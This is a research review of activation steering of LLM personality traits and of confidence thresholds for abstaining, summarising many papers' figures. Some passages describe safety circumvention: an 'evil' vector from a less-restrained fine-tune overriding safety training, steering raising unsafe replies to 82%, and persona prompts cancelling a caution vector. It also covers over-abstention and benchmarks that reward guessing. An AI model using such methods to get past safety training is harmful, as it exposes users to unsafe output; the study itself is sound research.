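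Steering worked best on exaggerated or undesirable styles. Hyperbole rose by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b, and rudeness and fabrication were also among the largest increases in Qwen3-8B. This group probably includes one kind of caution, a risk-averse habit of referring people elsewhere too readily. A psychologist judged that habit and nine other clinical traits undesirable, and steering could amplify at least nine of the ten.

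A model may be able to express a trait even when the usual way of finding a vector for it fails. Zeng and colleagues took an "evil" vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to be less restrained. When they added it to the original model, the average score for evil reached 62 at the best layer. The original model could produce the behaviour, but its safety training had blocked the usual way of finding the vector.

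### Steering two traits at once

Zeng and colleagues also tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at full strength to layer 20. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both lost more than 20 points.

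| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | 171 |

Only 29% of pairs of steerable traits combined well. Zeng and colleagues suggest that natural traits keep the model's behaviour from collapsing. This may be partly because natural traits do not depend on a vector, so a second vector has less to disrupt.

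Some of the collapses may also have happened because the total steering was too strong, rather than because the traits conflicted. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector 1.41 times as long as either one, and the sum is longer still if they point in similar directions. The destructive pairs had the most similar vectors on average. Zeng and colleagues tested pairs only at full strength, so some of the destructive pairs might have worked at half strength.

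The researchers conclude that persona vectors are better for describing a model's habits than for adjusting them like sliders. A slider should move its trait from any starting point without disturbing the others, but natural traits hardly move, intractable ones can't be moved by the usual method, and steerable ones often interfere with each other. The argument is persuasive for full-strength steering that increases a trait, which is mainly what they tested. They also did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, so some of the gains may not be specific to the traits.

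Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, make the opposite case, that developers can scale, add and subtract personality vectors with predictable results. They steered towards both ends of each of the Big Five, psychologists' standard personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These are some of the scores, from 0 to 100:

| Trait | Multiplier −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
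|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Inventiveness, which is close to curiosity, can be adjusted much like a slider. Dependability is already at its maximum but can be lowered, and self-interest is hard to steer. These results fit Zeng and colleagues' classes quite well, even though the two groups draw different conclusions. The results also suggest that it may still be possible to lower a natural trait.

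### Whether trait directions are independent

To check whether two traits can be tuned independently, researchers often measure the cosine similarity between the traits' steering vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the cosine similarities between vectors for the Big Five personality traits. Openness, which includes curiosity, had a similarity of 0.68 with extraversion, so a step of length 1 towards openness is also a step of 0.68 towards extraversion. Neuroticism, which includes anxiety, had similarities of between −0.41 and −0.55 with the other four traits. Only conscientiousness and extraversion were close to perpendicular, at 0.04. Some of the overlap may reflect how people behave, because psychologists also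 find that openness and extraversion tend to go together.

One remedy is to subtract the part that two vectors share. For openness and extraversion, this leaves a vector about 0.73 times its original length (√(1 − 0.68²)). But when Bhandari and colleagues made all five vectors perpendicular, steering became much weaker. They suggest that different traits depend on shared meanings, and that removing these pushes the model away from activations it can process normally. They therefore separated only the pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

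Other researchers have found less overlap. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They used regression to find the directions that best predicted the scores, and these directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. Feng and colleagues also describe their vectors as approximately perpendicular, though they found some overlap, such as between "nervous" and "careless".

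The difference may come from the methods. Bhandari and colleagues subtracted the average activations for low-trait text from those for high-trait text, which picks up everything that tends to accompany a trait. Regression gives more weight to whatever predicts the trait's score. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts a single vector for the desired combination instead of relying on separate trait vectors.

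A direction that predicts a trait may also fail to control it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tried to steer five separate agent traits but mostly found a single tendency to act instead of asking the user, which may be an artefact, because every measure came from the agent's use of tools. The model's activations predicted one of the five traits, risk calibration, well, but steering along the predictive direction did not control it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between how far apart the examples were in the model's activations and how well steering worked.

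*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for interference. Researchers usually derive each vector from an unsteered model, but applying one vector shifts the activations away from those used to derive the next. Hoppe and colleagues therefore trained their vectors in sequence, using a mixture of normal activations and activations that the earlier vectors had shifted by random amounts. They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, aiming for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, each scored from 1 to 5.

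| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Training in sequence changed all three traits much more and did less damage to the text. Higher perplexity usually means less natural text. But the comparison covers only one combination of traits. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that the safe strength for each trait falls as more traits become active, so the sliders are not fully independent.

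Feng and colleagues combined vectors by adding and subtracting them. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. They report only a few combinations in detail. Zeng and colleagues found that 64 of their 171 pairs combined well, so we would expect a few successes even if most combinations fail.

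### The cost to competence and fluency

Feng and colleagues report that steering hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. One model went from 71% to 70%, another from 66% to 67%, and a third stayed at 64%. But their method sets the multipliers separately for each conversation, and on MMLU it set them near zero. The result therefore shows that the method can leave steering nearly off when it isn't needed, but it doesn't show whether a strongly steered model keeps its knowledge.

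Bhandari and colleagues steered three models up and down on each of the Big Five personality traits. With the steering still on, they tested the models on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | MMLU: unsteered | Openness raised | Lowest result | ARC: unsteered | Openness raised | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
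| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.3 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 84 | 82 | 78 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 72.0 | 70.2 | 66.6 | 83 | 79 | 74 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 67.6 | 65.0 | 63.7 | 80 | 77 | 74 |

Steering lowered ARC scores in 23 of the 30 steered versions and raised them in only three, with an average change of −2.9 points. These losses were small but too consistent to be chance, although Bhandari and colleagues conclude that steering preserves general capabilities. Raising neuroticism lowered Ministral's score by nine points. Raising openness was among the less harmful changes, but it still lowered all three ARC scores.

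Multiple-choice tests can also miss most of the damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that the coherence of Qwen2.5-7B's writing collapsed under strong persona steering, while its MMLU scores barely changed. An instruction-following test also missed the early stages of the collapse. Coherence broke down sooner when the steering pushed towards an extreme persona than when it pushed towards neutral behaviour. Similarly, Hoppe and colleagues' sequential method raised perplexity by 46%, but scores stayed at 32% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 64% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

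The length of the answers probably explains much of this. A multiple-choice test may need only one correct letter, but errors can build up over a long reply. If steering gave each token a 1% chance of derailing the text, a one-token answer would stay intact 99% of the time and a 200-token answer only 13% of the time. Developers should therefore use long tasks to test whether a steered agent can still do its job.

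Bhandari and colleagues tried to limit the damage by choosing the strongest steering that kept average fluency at 3.5 or more out of 5. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fluency still fell from 4.7 to 3.4 when they lowered conscientiousness. The meaning of these scores is unclear because the published instructions for judging fluency are instructions for rating the personality trait. That may be a printing error, since the fluency scores don't follow the trait scores.

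### When the prompt and the vector disagree

Frising and Balcells tested how steering works when a prompt already gives the model a personality. They showed Llama 3.3 70B five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to pick the five that best described it. Without a character description, their most reliable vector moved the choices steadily from introverted to extraverted, though in uneven steps. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model kept choosing according to the description, and the vector had no effect at any strength they tested.

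Steering also had little visible effect on the model's answers to open-ended questions. Frising and Balcells could not steer more strongly, because the model produced gibberish when the multiplier went beyond 0.4 in either direction. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues added theirs at every token. Steering at every token might compare better with a written description, but Frising and Balcells did not test it.

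This makes a vector an unreliable way for a developer to enforce caution, because a user might be able to cancel its effect by describing a reckless character. Prompts and vectors can also have different side effects when used to produce the same personality. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a highly conscientious and agreeable persona. The model responded unsafely to about 4% of harmful requests when they used a prompt, and to 82% when they used steering.

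## Raising and lowering a model's confidence

A cautious assistant should decline questions it would probably get wrong, and making it sound more careful does not guarantee that it will. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a language model's confidence determines when it abstains, and whether changing that confidence changes the decision. In their four-phase experiment, the model first answers every question, then gets the option to abstain, then answers while the researchers steer its confidence, and finally receives an instruction about how sure it must be.

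They describe abstention in the two stages outlined earlier, with the model comparing its confidence in its best answer, C, with a threshold, T:

chance of abstaining = σ((T − C) / τ)

Here σ is the logistic function and τ sets how gradual the switch is. When C equals T, the model abstains half the time. Steering is meant to change C, and an instruction is meant to change T.

### Answering with and without the option to abstain

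The 1,000 questions come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The researchers turned them into a quiz with four options per question. The wrong options range from plausible to absurd. For a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, one wrong option is "Golden Gate".

In phase 1 the model had to pick an option, and the researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave that option. These probabilities were far too high, so the researchers rescaled them using 1,000 other questions. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rescaling turns a raw probability of 97%, with 1% on each of the other options, into about 50%.

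Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstained in phase 2 | Accuracy when answering in phase 2 | Implied threshold |
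|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% or 31% | 57% or 60% | 38% |

(The published figures for Gemma contradict each other, so the table gives both possibilities.)

GPT-4o's abstentions were not very selective, removing roughly 53% of its right answers along with 63% of its wrong ones. Even so, its confidence in phase 1 predicted its abstentions in phase 2 about ten times as strongly as did the question's difficulty, the question's wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

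The implied threshold is the confidence at which the fitted curve gives a 50% chance of abstaining. For GPT-4o it is about 77%, with τ at 20 points, so the model would abstain 27% of the time at a confidence of 97%. The threshold is uncertain, because the published coefficients for a simpler curve based only on confidence give 56%. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

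### Steering Gemma's confidence

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so phase 3 used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions that Gemma had answered correctly. They ranked the questions by the difference between the probability of Gemma's answer and the probability of abstaining. Average confidence was 64% in the high-confidence group and 29% in the low-confidence group. The two groups had a similar mix of option numbers, so that the vector would not just steer Gemma towards a particular option, such as option 2.

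Using only correct answers makes the groups equal in performance, but not necessarily in knowledge, since some of the low-confidence answers were probably lucky guesses.

The researchers then added or subtracted the vector just before Gemma answered each of 500 other questions. The steering was at most 6% of the size of the activations. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The table shows the results of the strongest steering in each direction, averaged over steering at each of layers 30 to 40. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

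| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Right, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 49.9% | 43.1% |

Abstention changed almost in a straight line with the strength of steering (a correlation of −0.99), so the setting clearly works by degrees.

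Accuracy could fall from 59.2% to 53.7% without Gemma losing any knowledge, because at high confidence it answered many questions that it would otherwise have declined. These additional answers were right about 51% of the time, which lowered the average. Lowering an answer threshold has the same effect without changing any of the answers. The extra caution also achieved little, since moving from high to low confidence removed about 29 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 30 right ones. Gemma's confidence in phase 1 was a poor guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.63.

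Kumaran and colleagues don't report a direct test of competence, which would steer Gemma while making it choose one of the four answers. Without steering, Gemma got 55.1% right when it had to answer. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, it got 49.9% of all questions right and declined 7.0%. If it would have got half of the declined questions right, its total would be 53.4%. With 500 questions, chance could explain the difference between 53.4% and 55.1%, so a large loss of competence is unlikely but a small one is possible.

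Steering may have changed a few answers. Just adding the option to abstain changed which of the four answers Gemma rated most likely in 22% of the questions it answered and 33% of those it declined. A vector that alters the model's activations could plausibly do the same.

### Whether steering changed confidence or the decision rule

The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They considered two such quantities. The confidence shift is the change in the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The policy shift is the change in how often Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

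The researchers multiplied the effect of steering on each quantity by that quantity's effect on the log-odds of abstaining. One unit of steering raised the confidence shift by 0.11, and each unit of confidence shift changed the log-odds by −5.15. The product, calculated from unrounded values, is −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The policy shift accounted for −0.22, or 26.2%. Adding the remaining direct effect of −0.32 would bring the total to well over 100%, which can happen because effects on log-odds don't simply add up.

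Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence and leaves the decision rule largely intact. But the 67.1% figure is nearly true by definition, because Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability and so abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than its best answer. The confidence shift measures the change in the gap between these two probabilities. Before steering, the best answer averaged 37% and abstaining averaged 25%. The strongest steering moved this 12-point gap by more than 20 points in either direction, enough to reverse it on a typical question.

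The vector has a similar problem. The researchers built it from the same margin, so it may represent a simple preference for the fifth option as well as a lack of confidence.

*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a useful check for this kind of bias. The paper steered Qwen3 while asking it whether partly written solutions to competition maths problems would turn out right. Positive steering made "yes" more common, but less common when the question was reversed, so the vector was not simply promoting the word. Kumaran and colleagues could have tried something similar by asking Gemma to rate its answers with no option to abstain.

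### Changing the threshold with an instruction

In phase 4, the researchers prompted each model to estimate privately the chance that its answer was right, to answer only if that chance was above a threshold T, and otherwise to ask an "oracle" for help. They raised T from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. All four models abstained more as T rose, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered increased by about 1.1 percentage points per step.

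The models did not follow the number exactly, however. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o should switch when T reaches 80%, but the formula gives 46%. The switch was also gradual. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o at 80% confidence abstains 45% of the time when T is 40%, and still answers 15% of the time when T is 100%. A user can therefore make it more or less cautious, but can't choose a precise standard.

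The wording of the instruction also matters a great deal. Gemma barely responded to the instruction that worked for GPT-4o, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to a stated threshold, but not that it would respond to a developer's own wording. In a follow-up experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 72.2% to 34.6% when warnings about being careful were removed from a request to answer or abstain.

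Raising the penalty for mistakes may not work as well as stating a threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models almost never abstained, even when penalties for errors made frequent abstention the best strategy.

It is less clear whether an instruction changes only the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues argue that it does, because confidence from phase 1 still predicted abstention at every value of T. But they measured that confidence before mentioning any threshold, so the instruction could not have affected it. The probabilities in phase 4 did change with the instruction. They reasonably interpret those probabilities as reflecting a decision the model had already made, but the results would look much the same if the instruction had also lowered the model's confidence.

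### Confidence in words

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its phase 1 answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. But adding the ratings to the probabilities improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. A single measure of confidence therefore leaves out something that affects whether a model abstains.

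Kumaran's follow-up suggests that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. Eight models answered questions, rated their confidence, and then decided whether to show each answer to a user. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The probabilities showed no such difference.

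The follow-up also steered a second model, Gemma 4 31B, using the part of the stated-confidence vector perpendicular to a vector based on probabilities. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because this model seldom abstained anyway. Gemma had given its answers before the steering began, so the steering could only change whether it showed them. A developer who can run a second pass could use the same arrangement to adjust caution without changing the answers.

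Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also found that it helps to separate rating confidence from solving the problem. They asked small models to rate their chance of solving a problem without solving it. As they increased the steering, Llama-3.1-8B's average rating on maths problems rose from 18% to 86%. Without steering, it was 45%. When the models had to rate and solve a problem in the same reply, stronger steering reduced their accuracy.

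Miao and Ungar provide better evidence of transfer than the four-phase experiment, which built and tested its vector on the same kind of question with the same prompt. A vector from maths problems changed Llama's average confidence rating on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, from 4% to 76%. Transfer was much weaker in some models, and Qwen2.5-7B's rating moved only from 58% to 69%. The study measured how likely the models said they were to be right, but did not test whether they would also decline more questions.

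### When confidence affects the work

In the four-phase experiment, each answer was a single digit, so confidence had little opportunity to affect how Gemma worked it out. A model that reasons at length can keep checking its answer before it finishes. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied when models stop checking, using three models with 32 billion weights each. In about 87% of attempts, the model proposed only one distinct answer but repeated it several times before finishing.

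They built a vector from the models' stated confidence at these points. It also controlled whether the model went back over its work, for instance by continuing with "Wait" or "But". When they began steering partway through an attempt, raising confidence shortened the remaining text by an average of 1,323 tokens, and lowering it lengthened the text by 2,511. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because they chose steering strengths that kept it nearly constant. Vectors built from five sets of questions were very similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85. The confidence vector therefore transferred between subjects, and also from the model's ratings to how it checked its work.

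Raising confidence from the first token had a clearer downside. The table shows average changes across five tests of maths, science and general knowledge when the same gentle steering started either immediately or after 5,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, steered from the start | Length, steered from the start | Accuracy, steered after 5,000 tokens | Length, steered after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
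| Olmo 3 32B | −2.3 points | −15.2% | −0.7 points | −7.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.4 points | −8.4% | +0.4 points | −3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | −1.2 points | −20.0% | −0.7 points | −10.4% |

On the 2026 AIME problems, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8% when steering began immediately. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early overconfidence makes a model skip necessary checks. Delaying the steering raised Olmo's accuracy to 79.2%, but across the five tests it also eliminated at least 48% of each model's reduction in length.

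## Telling a model how sure it must be before it answers

The easiest way to make a model more or less cautious is to put a confidence threshold for answering in the prompt, as Kumaran and colleagues did in the last phase of their experiment. This needs no training or access to activations, and a user can choose a new threshold for every question. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech want tests of language models to state a threshold too, because most tests now reward guessing.

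### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students facing a hard exam. If a test asks for someone's birthday, a model that guesses a date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that answers "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that maximises its expected score should therefore never abstain as long as some answer might be right.

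Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may unintentionally select for guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same group examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave a little, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with made-up facts.

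Some gaps in a model's knowledge are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that after initial training, a model will get at least about as large a share of facts wrong as the share that appears only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline such questions, but this lowers its accuracy scores.

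In an experiment with SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, a model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This cut Grok 4's wrong answers from about 47% of questions to about 15%, but it also cut its right answers from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

### Scoring with a stated threshold

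Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should come with its scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer depends on the threshold t:

penalty = t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one. (*Why language models hallucinate* gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with probability p of being right scores an average of p − 3(1 − p) points, or 4p − 3. That is +0.2 when p is 0.8, −0.2 when p is 0.7, and zero when p is 0.75. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9.

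The prompts in the experiment used an equivalent scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns the threshold t, and a wrong answer earns 0. At a threshold of zero, the prompt tells the model never to abstain, so the test measures competence directly. The same questions can therefore measure both what a model knows and how well it adjusts its caution.

They tried this on four leading models in February 2026, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The last three columns give the average score per question on the penalty scale, on which a model that always abstains scores 0.

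| Model | Accuracy, no instruction | Accuracy, told never to abstain | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.75 | Score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 71% | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 50% | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 49% | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 46% | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Claude Opus 4.5 got nine more questions right per hundred when it had to answer, so its ordinary accuracy understated its competence. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At a threshold of 0.9, Claude Opus 4.5 scored −1.01, so it must have answered at least 11% of the questions wrong. It would have scored higher by declining every question.

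### Whether small open models follow the number

A rise in abstention may have little to do with the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering the option to abstain. The main tests used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), three from each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For each model, Moon tested one version fine-tuned on example replies, one trained further on preferences between replies, and the released version.

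Every prompt contained a factual question. Some also stated the threshold in the wording that Kalai and colleagues used, and some added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained. It includes three larger models that Moon tested for comparison.

| Model | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Extra line only | Line and 0.5 | Line and 0.9 |
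|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9 | 66 | 66 | 57 | 79 | 80 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, though a stricter threshold should raise it.

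A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can't abstain much more often. But Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B could have, and their abstention rates rose by only about three points.

Moon also considers the possibility that the models followed the rule but internally gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct, and so declined nearly everything at any threshold. This would make them badly underconfident, but the confidence they reported suggests otherwise. The released OLMo 3 stated a confidence of 90% or more for 93% of its answers, yet it abstained on 97% of questions when the threshold was 0.5.

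Decisions on single questions provide stronger evidence. A model that follows the rule and has stable beliefs can't decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the 12 versions made inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the released OLMo 3 did so on 40%. The threshold might conceivably change the model's beliefs, and Moon's experiment could not rule this out, but users still couldn't predict how cautious the model would be.

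Other changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At the same threshold of 0.75, average abstention was 24% when the prompt described penalties in points, 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of the rule, and 55% when the prompt only gave permission to say "I don't know".

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that letting a model decline to answer can have an even larger effect. When they told Llama-3-8B to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of questions. The same instruction reduced the share that GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 29%. When they then asked GPT-5 mini for its best guess on every question it had declined, they found that it had withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones.

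Their own prompt asked for a stated confidence, listed some principles of honesty, and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With this scoring, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions and kept 81% of its right answers, a much better balance. But only about 65% of the answers it gave were right, so it earned 0.29 points per answer, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by abstaining.

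### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model then only had to compare that probability with the threshold. If the stated probability was 0.7, for example, it should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9.

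On Moon's measure, a model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. The measure penalizes gradual responses, so a model that switched from abstaining to answering at the right probability, but not sharply, might score only about 0.2. But the models also switched at the wrong probabilities. With thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the released OLMo 3 became equally likely to answer or abstain at stated probabilities of 55%, 64% and 68%. In Tulu 3, the switching point fell as the threshold rose.

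When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.18, and the released Tulu 3 reached 0.48. Some of the models could therefore do part of the comparison, but they did it much less when the prompt included a real answer. This may be partly because the choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability.

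Success on this test also did not carry over to ordinary questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31 with their own answers present, but these are the two models whose abstention rose by only about three points when they had to judge their own chances.

### Moving the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid the problem by letting ordinary software apply the threshold. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". Moon used questions with known answers to convert these probabilities into realistic chances that an answer was correct. The software released an answer only if that chance exceeded the threshold.

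| Threshold | Answered, extra line in prompt | Accuracy of those answers | Answered, external threshold | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

This setting can be adjusted by degrees, and it leaves competence unchanged because it acts on finished answers. The clearest benefit came at 0.5, where the models could answer far more questions. Moon found no clear sign that the external method was better at picking out right answers when it answered the same number of questions.

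The conversion did not carry over reliably to new questions. Half of Moon's questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and half from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the software released 29% of the answers, and fewer than three quarters of those were right. Always abstaining would have scored higher. Fitting the conversion on PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA made the software too cautious, which did less harm.

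A developer therefore needs labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask. Moon's tests on the released OLMo 3 suggest that a modest number can be enough. Using 100 questions gave a slightly worse result than always abstaining, and using 200 gave a slightly better one, at a threshold of 0.75.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon next tried to teach the released OLMo 3 to apply the threshold itself. The training data contained 2,276 trivia questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The correct response was the model's own answer if its estimated chance of success exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

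The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9. At thresholds it had not seen in training, it answered 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75, but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered the most. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question removed most of its caution, raising the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to about 93%.

Training at four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never made inconsistent decisions. At 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds not used in training, it did better than it would have by always abstaining. But its choices still didn't match the training rule closely enough to pass a test Moon had set in advance, and asking for a short reply still removed nearly all its caution. These results come from one training run, which also used 50% more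 examples.

Training at two thresholds did not appear to reduce competence. When the model had to answer, its accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on factual questions and 0.2 points on multiple-choice questions. On 200 school maths problems, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 82.5%, though this gain could be partly chance.

A separate attempt trained OLMo 3 to state a realistic confidence. In two of three runs, the model learned to report 29% for almost every answer. This made it less overconfident on average, but its stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In the run Moon checked, accuracy when the model had to answer fell by 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. After training, applying an external threshold of 0.75 to its stated confidence beat always abstaining.

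### Rewarding calibrated answers

Reinforcement learning can build the stated threshold into the reward. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. They compared four versions of the training, including a control in which the threshold in the prompt varied but the reward always used 0.75. None of the changes produced a consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so larger runs might do better.

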